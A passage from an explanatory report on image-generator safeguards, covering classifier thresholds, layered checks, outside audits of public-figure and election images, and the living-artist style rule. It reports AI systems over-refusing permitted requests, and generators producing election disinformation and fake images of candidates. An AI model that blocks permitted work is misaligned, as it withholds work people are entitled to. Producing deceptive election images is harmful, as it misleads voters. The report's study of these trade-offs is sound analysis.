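The difference between realistic traffic and the testers' requests matters when a developer sets a threshold. Many checks produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system blocks. A lower cut-off catches more forbidden images but also blocks more permitted ones. In realistic traffic, the chat refusals block only about one allowed request in 140 for the average user. But a cartoonist who draws politicians all week sends requests like the testers', and could expect about one allowed request in seven to fail. There are too few political cartoonists for this to show in the average. A developer who looked only at the testers'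 results could overestimate how often most people are wrongly blocked, and remove a layer that they would never notice.

About 7% of the realistic requests in the table ended in a forbidden image, a higher share than for the red teamers' requests. OpenAI drew the realistic set from across its safety categories, so it probably contains far more risky subjects than everyday traffic does, and the 7% is not an estimate for all ChatGPT images. OpenAI didn't explain why the red teamers' rate was lower.

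The extra refusals blocked allowed requests most often in the category of violent, abusive or hateful images, where OpenAI also discusses bullying with someone's likeness. On the human testers' requests in that category, the full system raised the share that produced no forbidden image from 91.4% to 95.2%, but it lowered the share of allowed requests served from 91.7% to 79.5%. OpenAI admitted that it is hard to separate bullying from self-deprecating humour, and a satirical picture of a senator raises much the same difficulty.

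Researchers outside OpenAI have found a similar trade-off. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems with harmless requests that looked risky and with harmful counterparts. The systems that responded more safely to harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% of the harmless requests in ChatGPT but only 18.5% through the API. For requests about individuals' private information, the ChatGPT version refused 88% of the harmless ones and 93% of the harmful ones, so a refusal was very weak evidence that a request was harmful. Through the API, these rates were 7.5% and 55%.

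Cheng and colleagues chose requests that were likely to be wrongly refused, and they judged what was harmless by their own standard, which may have differed from OpenAI's policy. They also tested ChatGPT on only 100 requests per category. The ChatGPT results are strong evidence that refusals can block harmless requests, but a poor guide to how often this happens to ordinary users.

Cheng and colleagues' results for another system, FLUX1.1-Pro, show the limits of relying on an output check. The system, they report, used an external checker for things like nudity and violence. It refused 97% of harmful violent requests and 86.5% of harmless ones, but only 10% of harmful requests about individuals' private information. A picture that invades someone's privacy often looks ordinary to a checker that doesn't have the request.

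A better classifier can wrongly flag fewer harmless images while catching almost as many harmful ones. While developing DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual imagery, OpenAI cut the share of harmless test pictures wrongly flagged from 22.3% to 10.4%, and the share of sexual pictures caught fell only from 88.9% to 88.1%. Results also vary by category. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the video tool's safeguards caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of permitted videos in that category. In the category without a likeness, the figures were 96.0% and 3.8%.

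Developers sometimes deliberately accept more errors of one kind than another, as OpenAI did with the 4o classifier that kept users from editing photographs of children. In OpenAI's test, the classifier recognised 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children but only 77.6% of 919 realistic pictures of adults. It mislabelled roughly 200 of the adult pictures, which seems acceptable for this rule.

### How two checks combine

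OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0's prompt check and output check against the same forbidden images. A separate model graded each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In standard mode, this process identified 685 forbidden images. The output check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658, so 469 images must have set off both.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
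|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the output check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected misses if the checks failed independently | about 20 | about 56 |

The last row comes from multiplying the two miss rates. In standard mode, the output check missed 87 of the 685 images, or 12.7%, and the prompt check missed 156, or 22.8%. If a miss by one made a miss by the other no more likely, the number of images that got past both would be

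685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

The actual number of images that both checks missed was 27, so the failures overlapped a little. The prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the output check missed. This rate of 69% is somewhat below its overall rate of 77%, evidently because some images were hard for both checks.

In thinking mode, the model turns many forbidden requests into safe ones before drawing anything. Of the 464 forbidden images it still produced, the output check caught 357 and the prompt check caught 222. Together they caught 406 and missed 58. If the two checks' misses were independent, both would have missed about 56 of the same images, so their misses overlapped almost no more than expected by chance. The pair missed 12.5% of the forbidden images, compared with 3.9% in standard mode, because each check on its own was weaker than in standard mode. The prompt check's recall fell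 from 77.2% to 47.8%.

A likely reason is that thinking mode had already stopped the obvious requests, and the remaining forbidden images came from less obvious wording. OpenAI didn't test this explanation. If it's right, a developer can't assume that a check will keep the same recall when the image model changes.

OpenAI's headline figure of 99.1% safe outputs in standard mode is accurate, but it makes the checks look better than they are because 78% of the images broke no rule in the first place. The recall of 96.1% is more informative about the checks, though it depends on the grader. If the grader and the checks miss the same violations, those images aren't counted as misses, and the reported recall is too high.

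A second check doesn't always add this much. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that checks on incoming requests stopped 97.25% of about 200 attempts at nudity or suggestive content. Adding checks on finished videos raised that to 97.59%, a difference of about one attempt, so most requests that got past the first stage also got past the second.

Wrongful blocks combine in a less welcome way. If the system blocks an image whenever either check objects, and the checks wrongly flag shares *p* and *q* of permitted requests independently, the share wrongly blocked is

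1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of permitted requests, and their mistakes are independent, the system wrongly blocks 1.99%. Adding a layer multiplies the miss rates together but roughly adds the wrongful-block rates, unless the layers tend to make mistakes on the same requests. Blocking only when both checks agree would prevent many wrongful blocks, but for Images 2.0 in standard mode it would have caught only 469 of the 685 forbidden images, or 68%. OpenAI published no over-refusal rate for Images 2.0, so nobody outside the company knows how many permitted images it blocked to reach 96.1%.

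### Political images and real people in Images 2.5

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 is the first of the two 2026 cards to divide the results by subject. OpenAI tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and retested Images 2.0 for comparison. All the prompts were attempts to produce forbidden images. Two categories come closest to the senator's case.

| Category | Model | Safe image made | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
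|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Political | 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Other | 2.5 Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Other | 2.5 Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in the share of forbidden images shown, in any category. Sunburst's apparent threefold improvement on Images 2.0 in the political category may amount to two pictures, because the political percentages are what one, two and three images out of about 283 prompts would give.

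The "other" category includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", which would worry the senator. It also includes religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the system past its rules, and requests based on uploaded images. The total doesn't show whether Sunburst's 1.64% consisted mostly of fake photographs of politicians or contained none. Including religious satire also makes it hard to count every block as a success, since people who favour permissive rules would want some of those images to get through.

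OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors, that small categories give imprecise results, and that the findings apply only to this fixed set of prompts. Comparing failure rates across cards is also risky, even when the model has the same name. In April, OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 in standard mode let through 27 forbidden images in 3,112 attempts, or 0.87%. In September, it reported 1.64% for the same model. Different prompts, a stricter grader or a change in the safeguards could all explain the rise, and the card doesn't give enough information to tell which.

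### Rules without a published test

The tables for 4o image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't give separate results for style requests or for ordinary portraits of public figures. OpenAI described refusals for living artists' styles in 2023 and 2025 but didn't report how many such requests they caught. In the first Sora, it used rewriting for the same purpose and again gave no figure. A painter therefore can't learn from these documents how often requests that include her name fail.

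Sora 2 blocked public figures in videos made from text, but its results table has no row for that rule. The closest rows cover forbidden political persuasion and sexual content that uses someone's likeness. For political persuasion, the safeguards caught 95.5% of forbidden videos and wrongly blocked 1.3% of permitted ones. The 2023 test of DALL·E 3 is still the only one in these system cards that specifically measured depictions of public figures, and it tested a ban that OpenAI has since dropped for still images.

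OpenAI's policy allows images of adult public figures by default, so a teacher may ask for a plain portrait of a senator at a desk. OpenAI has not published how often such requests are wrongly refused.

### A hypothetical million requests

Forbidden requests make up a much larger share of test sets than of ordinary traffic, which makes checks look more precise in testing than they will be in use. On about 500 synthetic prompts, the first Sora's filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 88.8%, so about one flag in nine was wrong. A much larger share of flags would be wrong with ordinary users, who rarely ask for election fakes.

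Suppose that a system receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) would produce forbidden images. Suppose also that its checks catch 96% of the forbidden images and wrongly block 0.7% of the permitted requests. Those two rates are close to OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 and for 4o on realistic requests, but the 0.1% is invented.

The checks would stop 960 forbidden images and let 40 through. They would also wrongly block 0.7% of 999,000 permitted requests, which is 6,993. Of the 7,953 blocked requests, about 88% would have been within the rules. If forbidden requests were ten times as common, that share would fall to about 42% with the same checks and thresholds. The true rate of wrongful blocks in everyday use could well be lower than 0.7%, because the test set behind that figure probably leaned towards risky subjects.

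If the developer lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 98% and the wrongful block rate doubles to 1.4%, the system stops 20 more forbidden images and blocks 6,993 more permitted requests, about 350 for each additional image stopped. Many developers would accept that tradeoff for sexual images of a real person. It is much harder to justify for style requests, because one more imitation changes little and the 350 blocked requests may include the painter trying to make her own exhibition poster. A single threshold for every rule would therefore be wrong for at least one of these cases.

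## Tests of deployed image generators

Outside testers send requests to image generators and count the results. They can't see which check stopped a request or how the developer graded it. Their tests are cruder than OpenAI's own, but they send the same requests to several companies' generators, and the companies don't choose those requests.

Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI ran the broadest of these tests in March 2026, sending 1,809 requests to each of 14 image models, 11 commercial and 3 open-weight. Sony owns film, music and game rights, so it has a stake in how often other companies' tools reproduce famous faces and characters.

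### Fourteen models and 201 names

The test covered 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, with nine requests for each. Three requests gave the name, and the other six only described the person, character or logo. The 46 celebrities were actors, musicians, entrepreneurs and artists, including Julia Roberts, Elon Musk and the South Korean actor Park Bo-gum.

The simplest request that named a person combined "a depiction of" and the person's name with a few words such as "real-life celebrity" and "actor". It didn't include a fake event, nudity or an advertisement. The results therefore show how systems treat a plain likeness, which is what people who want a consent rule care about, but they show little about how well the same systems block harmful pictures.

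A request could end in a refusal, a picture with nothing recognisable in it, or a picture in which an automatic detector found a celebrity, character or logo. The table gives refusals and pictures with such detections as shares of all requests, with and without names.

| Model | Refused | Recognisable result |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% |
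| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% |
| Three commercial models (Stability AI) | 1% each | 38% to 42% |
| Three open-weight models | 0% | 34% to 44% |

The open-weight models refused nothing, and Stability AI's commercial services were barely stricter.

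The Amazon and Runway models refused about 80% of the requests that gave a name. Nearly all the requests they accepted were for logos, which made up 39 of the 201 entries, so a request that named a celebrity almost never produced a picture. A company can evidently enforce a nearly complete ban on named celebrities. The test doesn't show how many acceptable requests such a ban would also block, because it included none that these companies clearly meant to allow.

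Google's results are harder to reconcile with its documentation, which describes a filter for celebrities. Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of requests in only one category, superheroes and villains. But the filter covers photorealistic depictions that violate Google's policies, and a plain "depiction" of an actor may not violate them.

OpenAI's older model, DALL·E 3, refused fewer requests than its newer one, GPT Image 1 (the API version of 4o image generation), but produced recognisable results less than half as often. Refusal counts alone would therefore make DALL·E 3 look like the more permissive model. DALL·E 3's API removes names when it rewrites requests, which probably explains much of the difference in recognisable results, though GPT Image 1 is also better at drawing what people ask for.

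### Requests that leave out the name

Across all 14 models, requests that gave a name produced a recognisable result about half the time on average. Requests that gave only a description did so 27% to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of description, and the systems refused only 7% to 8% of them. Luxi He and colleagues found a similar pattern with fictional characters in 2024.

Descriptions of celebrities led to a recognisable result only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for superheroes and villains. Imagen 4 had the highest rate for celebrities, at 20%.

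The developers' checks can't be the main reason the systems rarely produced recognisable celebrities from descriptions. The three open-weight models have no such checks, and they produced recognisable celebrities from about 3% to 6% of the descriptions, slightly less often than the average for all 14 systems. The systems also refused only 4% to 6% of celebrity descriptions.

A better explanation is that an ordinary description of a face, unlike a description of a costume, fits too many people. Hoag and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions, and its short description of the actor Daniel Craig mentions dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jawline and stubble.

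But celebrities still had the lowest rate when named requests were included, which vague descriptions can't explain. Refusals can't explain it either, because they were rarer for celebrities than for any category except logos. Hoag and colleagues suggest that some developers may have removed celebrities from the training material, trained the model to forget their faces, or altered faces in the finished image.

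A small gallery in the report illustrates the pattern. It includes 56 attempts to generate Craig, half with his name and half without. The systems refused seven, and the detector recognised someone or something famous in 19. The other 30 produced pictures it didn't recognise. For Wonder Woman, the systems refused 15 of 56 attempts and produced a recognisable picture in 40.

This is fairly encouraging for a developer who wants to keep a senator's face out of pictures. Checking requests for names would still let through many images of Wonder Woman, but far fewer of the senator. The test included no politicians, though, and its descriptions were short and machine-written. One gave Wonder Woman golden hair, although her hair is black. People who know what they want would probably describe it more accurately, so the rates for description-only requests may be too low.

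Google's Nano Banana refused more than a third of the written descriptions of celebrities, while Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused almost none. Such descriptions seldom led to a recognisable face on any model, so many of the prompts Nano Banana refused probably wouldn't have produced one either. Some may not have been refusals, because Nano Banana's API had no error code for blocked content. The researchers counted an "unknown" error as a refusal after checking some cases by hand.

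Fame made less difference to refusals than the researchers had expected. The systems refused the more famous names and characters only about 1.2 times as often as the less famous ones, but produced recognisable versions of them about 1.7 times as often. This suggests that the systems' limited knowledge of less famous people protects them more than the checks do. But a language model chose the "less mainstream" group, and anyone it could list was still fairly well known, so the results can't be extended to a town councillor or an illustrator with a few thousand followers.

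### How far to trust the detector

All the figures for recognisable results depend on the detector that classified only 67.7% of its test pictures correctly. It judged whether each picture contained anything famous without seeing the request, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. The researchers did not have people check the pictures from the main test, so the 40% for GPT Image 1 can't be assumed accurate to within a few points.

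However, the detector's false-alarm rate must have differed between sets of images. It flagged almost half of the negative pictures in its own test, and if it had flagged portraits of strangers as often, the celebrity descriptions would have scored far above 8%. The test pictures were harder because the researchers had searched for or generated each one as an image of a famous subject and then labelled the failures, many of which would have looked a lot like the subject.

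False alarms are more likely to have inflated the rates for characters and logos, while missed faces may have lowered the rate for celebrities. Both errors would exaggerate the difference between these rates. They probably don't account for all of it, but we can't tell from this test how much is real.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual rates, because every model received the same requests and the same detector scored the results. The refusal counts are more reliable than either, since they come from the error codes each service returned. But the codes don't show which check refused a request or why.

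Hoag and colleagues also tested software interfaces, which can be more lenient than the chat products most people use. Cheng and colleagues found this with DALL·E 3. The models in Hoag and colleagues' test are no longer current, and OpenAI has released three newer versions of ChatGPT Images since March 2026. The test did not include any models from Midjourney, Meta or xAI.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

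The Tow Center's test of October 2025 was much smaller but closer to the senator's case. Its researchers asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at the scene of a protest. CJR describes the results for five of the systems:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all fifteen |
| Meta AI | Refused only Taylor Swift |
| Gemini | Allowed realistic images of several figures, including Swift, Joe Biden and Donald Trump |
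| ChatGPT (4o image generation) | Allowed about half |
| Sora | Allowed nobody without a tagged cameo |

Image generators that allowed a request didn't always produce a likeness. Meta AI and Grok both failed to draw Zohran Mamdani accurately. He had become famous only that year, so their training data probably included few pictures of him.

ChatGPT's result is the hardest to interpret. It drew JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York, which fits OpenAI's policy of allowing adult public figures by default. The refusals could mean that the other people had opted out, as the policy allows, that the protest triggered a check, or that the system refused requests it should have allowed. The published results don't show which of these happened.

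Fifteen names and one scene are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the names were a random sample of public figures, a result of about half would be compatible with a true rate between roughly a quarter and three-quarters. The gap between Grok and Sora is wide enough that it doesn't depend on precise rates.

### The same 400 requests for 18 weeks

The results of a test run on a single date can also go out of date within days. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) therefore sent the same 400 requests to three services every week from August to November 2024 for *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. Their study is the most systematic academic audit of how image generators handle politicians.

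The researchers started with 200 headlines about eight American politicians, including Trump, Harris, Biden and Vance. They came from both reliable and unreliable news sites. When a politician had too little coverage, the researchers took a headline about the party's presidential candidate and changed the name. A language model turned each headline into a request for a photograph, then reworded it slightly to make a second version. The subjects ranged from an ordinary campaign speech to Harris staging a coup against Biden, so the requests resembled what people were reading about at the time.

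Over the 18 weeks, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked 17.0% of 7,200 requests and Stability AI blocked 14.8%. StarryAI, a smaller service aimed at artists, blocked none.

OpenAI and Stability AI reached those similar totals in different ways. OpenAI blocked 15% to 20% of requests in most weeks and removed the names from almost all the others. Only 1% of its rewritten requests still contained a politician's name, mostly because the rewriter had treated "Vance" as a first name. Stability AI blocked almost no requests until two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64%. It then blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians. The stricter blocking ended about two weeks after the vote.

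Greene and colleagues found no clear change in Stability AI's stated policy to explain this. Someone testing the service in mid-October would have found almost no limits on images of politicians, but a week later would have found it among the strictest. The Tow Center's results may also depend on when the tests were run, since OpenAI was tightening Sora's restrictions in the days before CJR published the results.

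OpenAI's decisions on individual requests were also erratic. Of the requests it blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. When it blocked at least one of the two versions of a request, it blocked both only about a quarter of the time. The researchers think the rewriting may be responsible, because it changes the text that reaches the image model. Stability AI almost always treated the two versions alike.

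The two companies also rarely blocked the same requests. Of the requests that at least one of them blocked, both blocked about 10%. If each had blocked requests at random at its own overall rate, the figure would have been about 9%, so there was almost no sign that they shared a view of which political images are dangerous.

The researchers counted blocks and rewrites but didn't check whether the finished pictures looked like the politicians. OpenAI tried at that time to prevent all images of public figures. Its removal of 99% of the names suggests good enforcement but doesn't prove it, because some of the pictures may still have shown a recognisable face. Hoag and colleagues' results for celebrities suggest that this would have been uncommon.

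### Fake ballots and fake memos

In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. The tests were based on 40 requests, half about candidates and half about voting, where a fake image doesn't need to show a public figure.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested newer systems in the spring of 2026. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the team based its requests on false stories that recur in every American election, such as rigged voting machines and fraudulent mail ballots. All six image generators produced convincing fakes, including an invented person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo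 reporting millions of ineligible voters.

Few of these requests named a public figure, so most of the results concern deception more than likeness. But Norden said the tools often added convincing details that nobody had requested, including government seals and real officials. A real official could therefore appear in a fake scene even when the user had named no one.

The Brennan Center repeated the test in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported that only one of the companies had made real improvements. Their headline overstates the results, since two companies had made convincing fakes easier to create and the others had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

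Images from Google's Gemini had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained. Meta AI had refused in April to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting, but it later produced one with some garbled text.

OpenAI was the company that improved. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that ChatGPT answered the election-fraud requests with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally made realistic fakes. Its fast and slower modes had also become more consistent with each other. In the spring, the fast mode had been more lenient about a fake Homeland Security memo, but by October it drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower mode refused.

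A cartoon seems a sensible compromise, because it lets a user illustrate an article about election fraud without giving anyone a usable fake. Ahmed is more critical of substitutions that change only one detail, such as when Runway drew a requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed considers that a weak barrier and thinks an outright refusal may sometimes be better. Any prompt rewrite that keeps most of a deceptive scene may still produce a largely deceptive picture.

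The Brennan Center's accounts are individual examples, so they can show that a system sometimes fails but not how often. The change from a refusal in April to a picture in October may reflect a weaker safeguard or just chance, given how much OpenAI's decisions varied from week to week in the 2024 audit. Gemini's missing watermark and ChatGPT's consistent use of cartoons are better evidence of deliberate changes.

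OpenAI's improvement may not have extended to candidates. The same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two findings are compatible because the Brennan Center mainly asked for scenes of election fraud and fake documents.

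This also reverses the pattern from 2024, when all the tools tested were particularly weak at blocking false claims about voting, but only some were weak at blocking false images of candidates (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024). OpenAI's 2025 policy change could explain the reversal. ChatGPT no longer refuses a picture just because it shows a politician, so the system has to detect the false claim itself, which is harder.

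NewsGuard's figure differs greatly from OpenAI's. In OpenAI's September test of Images 2.5, fewer than 1% of political requests designed to produce a forbidden image succeeded. The two organisations used different requests and probably disagree about what should count as forbidden. NewsGuard counts an embarrassing but invented picture of a candidate as a failure, while OpenAI's grader may have passed many such pictures.

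The Brennan Center also tested whether chatbots could recognise AI-made images. Most judged them authentic, even when they had generated the images themselves. The researchers repeated the test after a California law began requiring companies to mark the origin of their images and offer free detection tools, and the chatbots still failed. These marks do little to help a voter who asks a chatbot about a picture if the chatbot doesn't read them.

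### A missing rule or a broken one

Whether a picture counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. If the company has no rule against the picture, the gap is in the rules, and the company would have to decide to close it. When a system makes a picture that the company forbids, enforcement has failed and the company needs a better check.

Most of the Tow Center's results reflect what the companies allow rather than how well they enforce their rules. Grok generated images of all fifteen people because xAI had little objection to such pictures, so better classifiers would not have changed its result. Sora's refusals do show enforcement, because OpenAI had said it would block public figures who had not set up a cameo.

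Stability AI appears to have changed its rule in 2024, though it announced no change. It could presumably have started blocking requests about the candidates earlier, so it probably chose to be lenient until late October.

The election tests found both missing rules and poor enforcement. In the Brennan Center's first round, Grok replied that election disinformation wasn't among its disallowed activities. A chatbot's account of its own rules isn't always reliable, but Norden said this one seemed to match the instructions xAI had published. ChatGPT's enforcement was poor because one of its two modes applied a standard that the other didn't. The 2024 results for Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator also showed poor enforcement, since all three had policies against election disinformation.

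Hoag and colleagues' figures combine the two, and they can't be separated afterward. When GPT Image 1 draws Julia Roberts from a plain request, it breaks no OpenAI rule unless she has opted out. People who want a consent rule would still call that a failure, while those who would leave likeness to the law would see nothing wrong with it. The researchers warn that their results don't show whether any company is meeting its legal obligations.

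A more informative audit would test each developer's published rule with two sets of requests, one that the rule forbids and one that looks similar but is allowed. The first set could include a realistic picture of the senator accepting a bribe, and the second an obvious cartoon of the same scene. None of these tests paired requests this way, so they provide no estimate of how often deployed systems wrongly refuse pictures of public figures, which is the number that people who favour allowing such pictures most need.

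### No test of the living-artist rule

None of these audits asked for a picture in the style of a living artist, and there seems to be no comparable audit of how often systems refuse such requests. OpenAI hasn't published a refusal rate for them either. The earlier benchmarks that Hoag and colleagues list include one on artistic styles, with 3,840 style tags, but it is about how to measure similarity between styles. There is therefore far less evidence on whether the living-artist rule works than there is on public figures.

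Testers could run a basic audit at little cost by choosing pairs of painters who worked in similar ways, one living and one dead, and asking each system for the same harbour scene in each painter's style. If a developer enforces a rule against imitating living artists, its system should refuse mostly the requests that name living painters. The results would at least show whether OpenAI still enforces the rule it described in 2025, which is unclear from its 2026 documents.

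Counting refusals wouldn't be enough to test a system that rewrites requests. If asked for a harbour scene in a living painter's style, the system might return one with the style removed, or with most of it intact. Testers would then have to judge whether the picture was in the painter's style, which is much harder than recognising a public figure's face.

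## Whether "the style of a living artist" can be defined

Anyone who audits the living-artist rule, or trains a model to follow it, has to decide which requests it covers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its refusal applies when a user tries to make an image "in the style of a living artist", but it defined none of those words. The meaning of "living" seems clear, but the software still needs a way to check whether a particular painter is alive. "Artist" could mean one person, a pen name or a company with hundreds of employees. "Style" is the hardest of the three to define, but the meaning of "artist" caused problems first, within days of OpenAI publishing the rule.

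### Studio Ghibli and Hayao Miyazaki

Studio Ghibli made *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. Its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was 84 when OpenAI released 4o image generation on 25 March 2025. People immediately used it to redraw photographs and memes to look like frames from his films. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes a German entrepreneur who converted a photo of his cat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his X profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

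The University of Sydney (2025) reported that the White House made a Ghibli-style image of a woman crying during her deportation, and that the Indian government used the style to promote its prime minister. Illustration Québec objects to this kind of unapproved use.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, OpenAI said it still blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles", which it said people had used for "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations."

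ChatGPT did not follow this distinction reliably. The Decoder had first reported that ChatGPT was refusing Ghibli-style requests and citing copyright, but in The Decoder's own tests, some attempts produced the warning and others the picture. It suggested that the language model might be generating the warnings without any such restriction from OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* treated the refusal to imitate living artists as the end of the trend, although OpenAI had published the same rule in 2023. A rule is too vague to train a model on if journalists can read it as banning images that its author means to allow.

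Critics objected that Studio Ghibli's style is Miyazaki's own. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* described the pictures as in the style of both the studio and Miyazaki, and O'Brien and Parvini called it his "distinct style". On that view, OpenAI was refusing to imitate a living artist when a prompt named him, but doing so when it named his studio. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who is suing other image companies, called this exploitation and said OpenAI was using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products.

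Many people also quoted Miyazaki's remark that AI animation was "an insult to life itself." He said this in 2016 about a demonstration of a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head, which reminded him of a disabled friend, so he was not talking about AI-generated cat portraits. But he also said that he would never wish to use the technology in his work, so he probably wouldn't approve of them. The studio had not commented when O'Brien and Parvini published their article on 27 March.

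OpenAI's distinction has some merit. Hundreds of people draw a studio's films, and the films don't all look alike. *My Neighbors the Yamadas*, by Ghibli's other famous director, the late Isao Takahata, looks like a sketched newspaper comic. A large company can also defend itself better than a freelance painter can.

However, the people who asked for Ghibli pictures in March 2025 wanted the look of *Totoro*, not the *Yamadas*. The exception also works badly for the smallest studios, because an illustrator who works alone would lose protection by trading as a studio. A developer could instead ask whether the public identifies the look with one living person. That would probably cover Ghibli and leave out most large studios, but someone would have to judge each studio, and the model would have to learn the results.

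### Other places to draw the line

OpenAI previously used a rule that didn't require ChatGPT to know which artists were alive. Its instructions for DALL·E 3 had ChatGPT replace artists' names based on the date of their last work. Sources give two cut-offs because OpenAI changed the wording. The version that Willison (2023) quoted on 7 October 2023 excluded artists whose last work was less than 100 years old. By 24 December, the cut-off was 1912, according to *What is DALL-E 3?* (stevenlee090, 2023). *Exploring the DALLE Tool Guidelines Provided by ChatGPT* (tykimos, 2024) gives the same year in a version from July 2024.

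The October version named Van Gogh and Klimt as artists ChatGPT could mention. The 2024 version replaced Klimt with Goya, since Klimt painted until 1918, after the 1912 cutoff. The fixed date was stricter from the start, because a 100-year limit in 2023 allowed artists who had stopped work by 1923. The difference also grows, since a 100-year limit admits more artists every year. OpenAI never explained why it chose 1912. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* pointed out that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the instructions, though the same text appeared for different accounts.

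Both versions were much broader than the rule OpenAI had announced. Its system card of 3 October 2023 mentioned only living artists. Four days later, Willison quoted instructions that named Picasso, who died in 1973, as an example of an artist to avoid. By 2024 the rule also covered "creative professionals or studios", which would have included Ghibli. The studio exception of 2025 therefore loosened the rules ChatGPT had been following.

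A date cut-off is easier to apply because a language model's output is more likely to be right about roughly when a painter worked than about whether she died last month. But the cut-off also restricts the styles of about a century of artists who are dead and can't lose commissions.

As a compromise, a developer could restrict an artist's style for as long as copyright lasts. In the United States and the European Union, copyright in new works usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Under that rule, the developer would restrict Picasso's style until the end of 2043 but would have stopped restricting Frida Kahlo's at the end of 2024. The developer would be using only copyright's time limit, since copyright doesn't protect style itself.

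A developer could also keep a list of artists who ask for protection. The developer would not need to track artists' dates of death, and the system would not refuse requests for the styles of artists who don't mind. But like most opt-outs, the list would miss artists who have never heard of it.

### Five cases under four rules

The table shows how each rule would treat the same five requests. "Restricted" means the developer would refuse the request or remove the style from it.

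| Style requested | Living artists only (OpenAI, 2025) | Last work after 1912 (DALL·E 3) | Copyright term | Artists who ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living painter | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted if she asked |
| A painter who died last year | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted for about 69 more years | Depends on whether requests outlast the artist |
| A studio | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted, with the term usually running from publication | Restricted if it asked |
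| A pseudonymous illustrator | Unclear | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted if the illustrator can prove the name is theirs |
| A description with no name | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed unless the developer also compares pictures |

OpenAI's rule produces its oddest result with the painter who died last year. Her style becomes available on the day she dies, when her family may be about to sell her remaining pictures. In practice the change would come later, because a language model trained before she died will keep treating her as alive until someone corrects it. A developer could avoid both problems by extending the rule for a fixed period after death, such as ten years.

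A model's training data may include a pseudonymous illustrator's signature and thousands of their pictures but nothing that identifies the person. It seems sensible to assume that an illustrator who posted new work recently is alive. Some pen names are also ordinary words, so a blocklist that included them would interfere with requests unrelated to the illustrator.

The copyright column is awkward to apply to studios. In the United States, a company's work generally stays in copyright for 95 years after publication, so a 1988 film is protected until the end of 2083. But a studio's style can span many films, and if each new film restarts the term, the style would stay restricted for as long as the studio keeps making films and for decades afterward.

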